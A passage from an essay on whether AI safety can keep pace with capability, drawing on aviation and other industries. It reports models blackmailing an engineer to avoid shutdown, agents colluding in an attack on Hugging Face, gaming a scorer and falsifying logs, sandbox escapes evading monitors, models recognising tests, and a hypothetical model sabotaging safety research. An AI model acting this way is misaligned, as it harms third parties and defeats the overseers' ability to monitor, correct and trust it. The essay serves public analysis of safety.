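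One of these changes has already made a once-effective safety method inadequate. In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the behaviour of Anthropic's own Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but did not prepare the model to act on its own. Mars Observer's engineers had similarly relied on equipment that had worked well in Earth orbit.

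This failure happened in a test, so nobody was hurt and the researchers could look for the cause. It supports the optimists' view that developers can learn from mistakes. But it also shows that changing how people use a model can make old evidence unreliable, even when the model is built in much the same way.

### The attack on Hugging Face as an accident inquiry

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, at a time when nobody had much experience of thousands of agents working together. Within days, hundreds of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt was from the safety research group Redwood Research.

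In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

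OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be beaten in the way the instructions require. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

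More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Most were copies of one model, so a flaw in one copy was likely to be in the others too. Counting on some agents to restrain the others would have been the same mistake an engineer makes in assuming that identical pumps fail independently.

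A flight recorder cannot alter its data to mislead anyone, but the agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and looked for ways to falsify it. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries. Those the investigators found were all small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of free computing. About 5% of the agents involved had run on the same model. The AI analysts made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed.

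American air-crash inquiries work under very different rules:

| | US air-crash inquiry | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to hold it | The National Transportation Safety Board, under federal law | OpenAI, by agreement with the investigators |
| What it covers | Whatever the board thinks relevant | Seven agreed questions and dates that OpenAI set |
| Access to evidence | The board can compel people to provide it | OpenAI chose what to provide |
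| Underlying cause | The board states a probable cause | Outside the agreed scope |
| Publication | The board controls its own report | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| Time taken | Usually one to two years | Four weeks |
| Follow-up | The regulator must answer the board's recommendations | None required |

The most serious omission was the cause. One researcher noted that developers had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in some circumstances, which might explain why so many joined in, but the agreement did not allow the investigators to pursue this. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned corrections, and the company redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Under the same terms, investigators of the Comet could have reported that the cabin tore open, but not why the metal cracked or whether the next cabin would also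 fail.

The investigation still achieved a lot in four weeks. The investigators disclosed the limits of their access and said that, apart from the redactions they described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also corrected and expanded their early findings after OpenAI twice invited them back. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address it. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

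AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident, which involved Mythos 5. It resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These measures make it harder for a model to reach real people during a test, but they do not explain why a model would try. In that respect they are more like a stronger cockpit door than the Comet's rounded windows, which addressed a cause of the crashes.

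Outside access has since improved at Anthropic. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported in October that the company had given six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. But access does not guarantee that other developers can learn from what the outsiders see. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers move faster. That assessment dealt with the use of AI in research rather than an accident, but the same conflict would arise if a secret training method caused an accident.

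### Which alignment training carries over

After finding the gap in Claude's safety training, Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways to fill it. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three fictional situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Most of the results below are for Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training on text ended before Anthropic published these scenarios, so that training could not have included them. Training data is measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

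| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that include ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was very different from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it, without tools or any incentive to misbehave. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that training on it produced the same improvement as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit, where training on test-like examples did not reduce misbehaviour.

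Anthropic had seen the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released. It had trained the model on situations like the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In less familiar situations, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Some carmakers had likewise strengthened only the side of the car they knew crash testers would hit.

The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Few of these involved blackmail, but the best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits lasted through later trial-and-error training. For optimists, this is some of the most encouraging evidence, because it suggests that a model can learn a general disposition as well as a list of forbidden acts.

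The results were also surprisingly sensitive to detail. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the model answers to fit its constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Models also misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their best methods work, so they can't be sure which details will matter for the next model.

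These experiments mostly tested whether training in one situation improves behaviour in another, but pessimists doubt whether training that works on one model will work on a much more capable one. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how the effect changes as models grow. They write that aligning superintelligent systems remains unsolved.

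The effects of training don't automatically carry over even from one situation to another. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data before they found the ones that carried over best, and the most obvious approach had little effect. Good generalisation is possible, but developers have to check for it each time. Hubinger says Anthropic has still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems.

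### Models that recognise a test

Testing becomes less reliable if a model can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, which from about 2009 sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

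Evaluation awareness reduces the evidence a test provides. Suppose a model gets through 1,000 tests without misbehaving. By the 3/n rule, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. But if it recognises 900 of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

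Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when researchers repeated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. If training explains it, developers learned from an accident as aircraft makers do, but they may have learned very little if the models recognized the test.

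A developer can also look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, or have another AI watch what the model does. In December 2026 AISI published measurements of how well such monitoring works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

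凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news service, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best model managed only six-minute problems. A model that can do more thinking without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

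In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

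These experiments measured what models can do when told to, not how often they would do it unprompted. Monitoring also remains useful. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved" and that oversight therefore matters more than ever. Airlines fitted better recorders as aircraft became more complicated, whereas some of the best evidence about AI models is becoming less informative as the models improve.

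### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second assessment of the dangers of its own models. It argued that they probably had no hidden, severe misalignment, partly because earlier Anthropic models had shown none. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weaknesses in its case, including the chance that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow. The argument from earlier models, like the one Downer thinks regulators rely on for new airliners, works only if the design has not changed too much.

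Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that the previous rating was "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

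The reviewers called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

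METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined an earlier assessment, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The review likewise relied partly on what the models could not yet do, and it raised the problem of evaluation awareness. For at least a year, then, the reassurance has rested partly on limits in the models' capabilities that developers are working hard to remove.

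Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being seriously misaligned and, if it is, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The chance of both is 0.05%. If a stronger successor is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the chance of both rises to 2.5%, which is 50 times as high, even though alignment methods have not gotten worse. So the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that those methods work.

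### How much weight the encouraging evidence deserves

Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike both think current models have been easier to align than many people feared. Leike told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models", as aircraft makers do. Researchers can also create small misaligned models on purpose and study them as biologists study fruit flies. Hubinger values these models because researchers can try a remedy, see whether it fails and try again. But both men think the hardest problem, overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, has not yet been tested.

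Adrià Garriga-Alonso and David Dalrymple give the encouraging evidence more weight. Garriga-Alonso argues that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, because training is very expensive, models improve slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been smooth. If so, each model will be only slightly stronger than one that developers already understand. Dalrymple is hopeful that such models can help people oversee their successors. Greenblatt says basic versions of this approach have worked better than he expected, but he thinks many methods will start to fail once models far exceed human ability.

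The optimists' plan works best if each model is trustworthy enough to check the next. A misaligned model could defeat the plan even if it were too weak to take over the world. It could do poor safety research that looked good, or help train a successor that shared its aims and leave any takeover to that successor. Developers would see a series of small, apparently successful steps.

One important ability can also change suddenly while overall progress is smooth. Models went from solving six-minute problems without written working to solving 40-minute ones, a nearly sevenfold increase that weakened a method developers were using to check them. If an aircraft maker found that its flight recorders captured less with each new design, it would have to slow down or find another source of evidence.

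Still, some of the evidence from current models is relevant even to pessimists. Kutasov and colleagues found the cause of a serious failure, corrected it and showed that the correction worked in situations unlike those in training. Their results give anyone who expected alignment training to produce only narrow obedience a reason to be more optimistic. How much more optimistic depends on whether the same methods keep working as models gain new abilities.

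To get better evidence on whether lessons carry over to stronger models, developers could predict, before training a new model, how often it will misbehave in situations that earlier models never faced. They could then publish both the prediction and the result. A run of accurate predictions would be good evidence, as it was for the Parker Solar Probe component. Making accurate predictions would require a better theory of why alignment training works than researchers have now.

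## Whether there is time for safety work to catch up

Developing a theory that predicts how the next model will behave would take time. Safety engineers in earlier industries usually had decades. Whether alignment researchers have enough time depends on how quickly they can make AI safer and how quickly AI becomes able to do serious harm.

### How long earlier industries took

The table gives the time from first wide use until a measure of risk had fallen by at least 80% and stayed down.

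| Technology | First wide use | Measure | When the fall reached 80% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US driving | About 1920 | Deaths per mile | By 1972 | About 50 years |
| Jet air travel | About 1960 | Passenger deaths per boarding | 1998–2007, compared with 1968–1977 | About 40 years |
| US nuclear power | Early 1970s | Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor | 2000s, compared with 1980 | About 30 years |
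| Computers on the internet | Mid-1990s | Losses reported to the FBI | Not yet, and still rising in 2025 | About 30 years so far |

These measures are not equivalent. A reactor shutdown is a warning sign rather than a harm, and the FBI's figure is a total that grows as more people go online. Jet safety may also have improved sooner than the table shows, because the figures for boardings start in 1968. But the periods would still be decades long under any plausible measure, and many AI forecasters expect to have only a few years.

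Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, makes the same comparison with aviation in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about 100-fold, and thinks AI might advance in a decade by the equivalent of going from bicycles to spaceships. Aviation engineers also had one outcome to track, whether the aircraft landed safely, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence.

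### When falling risk is enough

In a simple model, use of a technology doubles every C years and harm per unit of use halves every S years. After t years, total harm is its starting level multiplied by 2^(t/C − t/S), so it falls only if harm per unit of use halves faster than use doubles (S < C).

Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, so traffic doubled every 12.7 years. The risk of death per boarding halved about every nine years, faster than traffic doubled, so total deaths fell. The risk in 1968–1977 implies about 890 deaths a year at 1970 traffic, and the risk in 2018–2022 implies about 330 at 2019 traffic.

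American roads went through both possibilities.

| Period | Exposure doubled every | Risk halved every | Change in annual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel, 1970–2019 | 12.7 years | 9.0 years | Down 63% |
| US driving, 1920–1972 | 11.0 years | 20.5 years | Up 357% |
| US driving, 1972–2011 | 31.8 years | 19.5 years | Down 42% |

Driving in the United States became safer at almost the same rate before and after 1972. Annual deaths began to fall mainly because mileage grew more slowly. If mileage had kept doubling every 11 years, about 160,000 people would have died in 2011 instead of 32,479, even with the same improvement in safety. The federal safety standards still mattered, because earlier gains from traffic signals and better brakes would eventually have run out. But the figures suggest that slower growth in a technology's use can do as much for safety as faster safety work.

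### AI's rate of improvement

No one has a good measure of how much dangerous exposure to AI is growing. The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. On METR's new, harder tasks, the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

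The next table gives total harm after a year for different rates of safety progress, assuming that exposure to AI also doubles every 3.6 months.

| Harm per use halves every | Total harm after one year |
|---|---|
| 9 years, as in air travel | 9.3 times as much |
| 1 year | 5 times as much |
| 6 months | 2.5 times as much |
| 3.6 months | The same |
| 3 months | 37% less |

A time horizon measures ability, not exposure or harm, so this calculation illustrates the problem but is not a forecast. More than a billion people already use AI, so the number of users could double only about three more times before including everyone on Earth. The number of AI agents, and the time each works unsupervised, could grow for much longer. A more capable model might also do more harm per use, because a longer task gives it more chances to cause damage. In that case, safety work would first have to stop the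 risk per use from rising.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a single failure could be final.

The 3.6-month figure seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. The trend may not last, however. *METR Time Horizons* recounts METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a large share of computing budgets. By November 2026 METR had not found a slowdown.

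### What could make safety work faster

AI developers can deploy fixes much faster than most earlier engineers could, because a fix can reach every copy of a model on their servers within days. Google's work on Android is perhaps the best precedent for how much this helps. After its programmers adopted memory-safe languages for new code, the yearly number of memory vulnerabilities halved about every 2.2 years. That is four times as fast as risk fell in air travel, but only a seventh as fast as AI time horizons double.

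Experiments are faster too. Researchers can put a model into the same situation thousands of times, change one part of its training, and try again within days. Kutasov and colleagues could train several versions of the same Claude model and measure which misbehaved least, whereas Kahane had to infer the effects of seat belts from decades of crash records.

The largest difference from the precedents is that AI can work on its own safety. METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how much AI can speed up research in general. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The estimate is uncertain, since METR writes that much of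 the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public version had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research, and that computing power for experiments has not run short. This counts against economists who expected such a shortage to prevent any large acceleration. Davidson still thinks a shortage could limit progress later.

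Faster research does not help safety catch up if AI speeds up capability and safety research equally. Suppose exposure doubles every 12 months and risk halves every 24 months, so total harm rises by 41% a year. If AI doubles the speed of both changes, the periods become 6 and 12 months, and total harm doubles every year. For safety to catch up, AI has to speed up safety research more than capability research, or people have to give safety research a larger share of AI's labour.

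Some evidence suggests that AI currently helps safety research less than capability research. Developers can train models intensively on work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but much alignment research depends on judgement, including about what to test and whether a good result means what it seems to. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of safety research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses may be temporary, but an AI that improves at coding before it improves at judgement will speed up capability research first.

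Barak also objects to relying on an AI scientist to solve alignment because he expects no clear gap between AI that can do expert research and the wide use of powerful AI agents. He expects companies in many countries to deploy whatever works, one industry at a time, so AI will already be running important systems by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. He also doubts that alignment needs only one brilliant idea. An AI that finds software flaws, for example, is useful only if someone has already built a secure way to send corrections to users. Barak therefore wants companies to devote a fixed, sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety at all times, rather than plan to switch to safety at the right moment. He is not pessimistic about the outcome, and thinks humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence.

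### What takes time anyway

Running many copies of a model can much sooner reveal faults that occur at random, but not faults that need time to develop. Mars Observer's valves probably leaked because they had to hold for eleven months, and testing a thousand identical spacecraft for a week would not have revealed the problem. Some AI failures could be like this. A model might change its aims only after months of work with other copies of itself, or a company's staff might gradually stop checking results that have always been right. If a fault takes six months to appear, time horizons will have more than tripled in that time at METR's rate, and the company will probably have moved on to a stronger model.

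Institutions are slow as well. An American air-crash inquiry usually takes one to two years. In that period, AI time horizons would grow 10-fold to 100-fold. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He says that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now produce most of the leading developers' software.

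Even specialists who know about a danger can take decades to remove it. Barak's example is MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Thousands of organisations each had to replace MD5 themselves, although doing so took little money and no new discovery. A handful of AI developers should be able to coordinate more easily, but power companies, hospitals and governments would also have to prepare for stronger AI, and they are more like the organisations that kept MD5.

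### How much time people expect to have

Paul Christiano has long expected researchers to learn a lot about alignment by experiment, so his recent pessimism is mostly about time. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies go as fast as they can. In an interview with Patel that month (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within that year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

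Christiano thinks better scoring of models' work will help for the next few generations. But he doesn't think any current approach has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving one another. That plan depends on the research METR found models were weakest at, and it would leave people little time to check the answer.

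In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how soon society feels the effects. If they are right, exposure in the model would double much more slowly than time horizons do, which would leave more time for safety work. They also stress that AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers differs from its progress on open-ended ones.

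Their argument is persuasive for harms that depend on customers. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI system cannot be harmed by its mistakes before then. The argument applies much less to what a model might do inside the company that built it. About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on an OpenAI research model that no customer had ever used. Christiano also worries mainly about companies using AI to develop more AI, which they can do without any outside organisation changing how it works. Both sides could therefore be right, because AI could affect the economy slowly while a danger grows quickly in a few data centres.

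### Proposals to slow down

If safety work cannot be sped up enough, the alternative is to make AI's abilities double more slowly. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time". Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not call for an immediate one.

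*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that matter. It compares studying those models to learn about dangerous AI with experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, extra time is more useful to safety researchers later in AI's development, but competition is also fiercest then.

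In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a speed limit that would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, citing the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

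To find an upper limit on what these waits could achieve, suppose a company produces one new model every 110 days, the time it takes for time horizons to double, and makes no progress while it waits.

| Wait before each new model helps build the next | Growth in time horizons per year |
|---|---|
| None | 10-fold |
| 14 days | 7.7-fold |
| 60 days | 4.4-fold |
| 90 days | 3.5-fold |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep using the previous model. To gain one extra year, a company would need 26 waits of 14 days, or between four and six waits of the length Amodei recommends. At the current pace, six generations would take nearly two years without the waits, and Christiano thinks the worst could happen sooner than that.

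The waits could still help safety work by more than the days they add. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that Anthropic's rule covers research to make future models more capable. The company could therefore use a new model for safety work first, deliberately creating a small version of the gap that Barak does not expect to occur by itself. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees moved to safety work at the same time.

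Christiano wants companies to stop earlier and for longer. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he says companies should "stop that right now", referring to their work on better algorithms. He told Patel that they should not resume until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise a company that noticed its AI going wrong would find it too risky to stop, because a rival might already have a stolen copy. Others object to who is proposing the limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race between companies is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning.

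### Whether anyone has slowed down before

Microsoft offers the closest precedent from a competitive industry. In February 2002, after a series of damaging attacks, it stopped most work on new Windows features so that more than 8,000 employees could learn about security and search the code for flaws. This took about two months, twice as long as planned. Windows Server 2003, the next version for businesses, needed far fewer serious security fixes in its first year than Windows 2000 had. But Microsoft missed a flaw that the Blaster worm used in August 2003 to infect computers around the world. The company could also delay new features with little risk of losing customers, since nearly every personal computer already ran Windows.

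De Havilland had no such protection from competitors. The redesigned Comet returned to passenger service in October 1958, more than four years after the government grounded the original. Three weeks later, Pan Am began flying the larger Boeing 707, which outsold the Comet by about ten to one.

Biologists once paused some genetic research before it had hurt anyone. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. Scientists appear to have complied. The following February about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued detailed rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could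 buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

The Asilomar pause did little lasting damage to a valuable technology, though it may not have prevented any harm either. It was easier to arrange than a pause in AI would be. Most researchers depended on public grants, and the first big company in the field, Genentech, was not founded until 1976. The scientists could also specify which experiments to postpone, whereas almost any improvement to an AI model might make it more dangerous.

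A later pause in biology was closer in length to Amodei's proposal. In January 2012, after two teams had made bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work. The pause lasted a year because governments needed longer to decide on safety rules. A fixed wait may therefore be too short if it is meant to give institutions time to act. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen both its waiting period and its training delay.

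Rival governments have found it harder to keep a voluntary pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, partly because of public alarm about fallout. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. In 1963 the original three countries signed a lasting treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which could be detected from a distance. It left out underground tests, partly because the three countries could not agree on inspections. A limit on AI research would also be hard to verify, since much of the work happens inside data centres where outsiders cannot see what the computers are doing.

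## Whether developers have reason to apply what is known

Extra time makes AI safer only if developers use it for safety work and then apply what they learn. Carmakers knew how to protect people in a crash years before most of them did so. Whether AI companies do better depends on what they gain by applying a safety measure and what they lose by leaving it out.

### Safety that customers pay for

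Optimists argue that safety is part of what makes AI useful. Passengers avoid aircraft that are likely to crash, and customers likewise don't want an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files. On this view, a company that makes its AI more obedient will sell more of it, so competition should push developers towards alignment even if no law requires it.

Barak describes this view in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* and accepts part of it. He expects that as people give AI agents more important work, safety will become critical to the agents' usefulness and customers will become more willing to pay for it. But he doubts that markets and other institutions can adapt as fast as the technology changes.

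The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes safety as something a society supplies well in some conditions and badly in others. Markets supply it well when a danger is immediate and obvious and falls on the customer. Crashes ruined sales of the Comet airliner, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer jets. Nielsen thinks market pressure also helped produce the training methods that made early chatbots safer.

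Markets do much worse when the harm falls on other people, takes years to appear or is hard to measure. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were safe for the owner but damaged the ozone layer, which protects everyone from ultraviolet light. A household gained almost nothing by paying more for a refrigerator without CFCs, so governments had to agree on a treaty to get rid of them.

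AI failures vary in the same way.

| Failure | Who suffers | How a customer would find out |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant ignores an instruction | The customer | At once |
| An assistant gives a convincing but wrong analysis | The customer | Perhaps never |
| An agent breaks into another company's computers | The other company | From the news, if at all |
| A model sabotages safety research inside the company that built it | Possibly everyone | No customer sees it |

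Competition gives developers a strong reason to fix disobedience that customers notice. It gave OpenAI much less reason to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents ran on a model that no customer had used. Competition is therefore a better reason for optimism about everyday reliability than about preventing the failures that worry pessimists.

Nielsen adds that alignment can increase danger by making AI more attractive to buy. Sales of fairly harmless systems pay for the development of more powerful ones. As knowledge of how to build these spreads, somebody will eventually build a dangerous system without the safeguards. He thinks this could destroy humanity even if the leading companies solve alignment. His argument is weaker if aligned systems can defend people against dangerous ones.

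### Making companies pay for harm

Economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm a product does to other people. Nielsen considers one for AI, but sees no good way to set the rate. Estimates of harm vary widely even for carbon dioxide, whose emissions are easy to measure. The Obama administration put the harm at roughly $50 a tonne, the first Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at more than $200. An AI model's danger may not be visible before it causes harm. For a system able to wipe out humanity, the right tax would have no limit. Nielsen still thinks narrower taxes, for example on security flaws, are worth trying.

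Lawsuits avoid the need to set a price in advance, but a company cannot pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can expect to lose only 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Fear of lawsuits would therefore justify spending up to $5 billion to remove the risk, a twentieth of what removing it would be worth to society.

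### What pushed earlier industries

Aviation companies have very strong incentives to apply what they know about safety, but even these do not guarantee that a company will do so. Airlines cannot hide a crash, and passengers can choose another airline. The National Transportation Safety Board does not regulate aviation, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as the manufacturer. The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, yet a few years later its workers left the bolts out of a door plug.

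Carmakers became subject to liability for crash safety and to federal safety standards at about the same time. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that General Motors did not have to design its cars to be safe in a collision, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. In March 1968 another appeals court disagreed and let a driver, Erling Larsen, sue the company over a steering column that had struck his head in a crash. It reasoned that a manufacturer can foresee crashes even if it does not intend them. The first standards under the 1966 car safety act had taken effect two months earlier, so it is hard to tell how much liability and regulation each contributed to safer cars.

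Nuclear companies need a licence to run a reactor. Lawsuits put less pressure on them, because Congress limited their liability in 1957 after companies and insurers refused to accept the full cost of a major accident. That left the regulator with most of the responsibility for keeping unsafe plants from starting up.

Software companies have faced the weakest pressure. Their licences usually disclaim responsibility for losses, and buyers cannot easily tell secure products from insecure ones. The European Union agreed in 2024 to extend its product liability rules to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. Those rules mainly cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would do little about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

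### State laws on advanced AI

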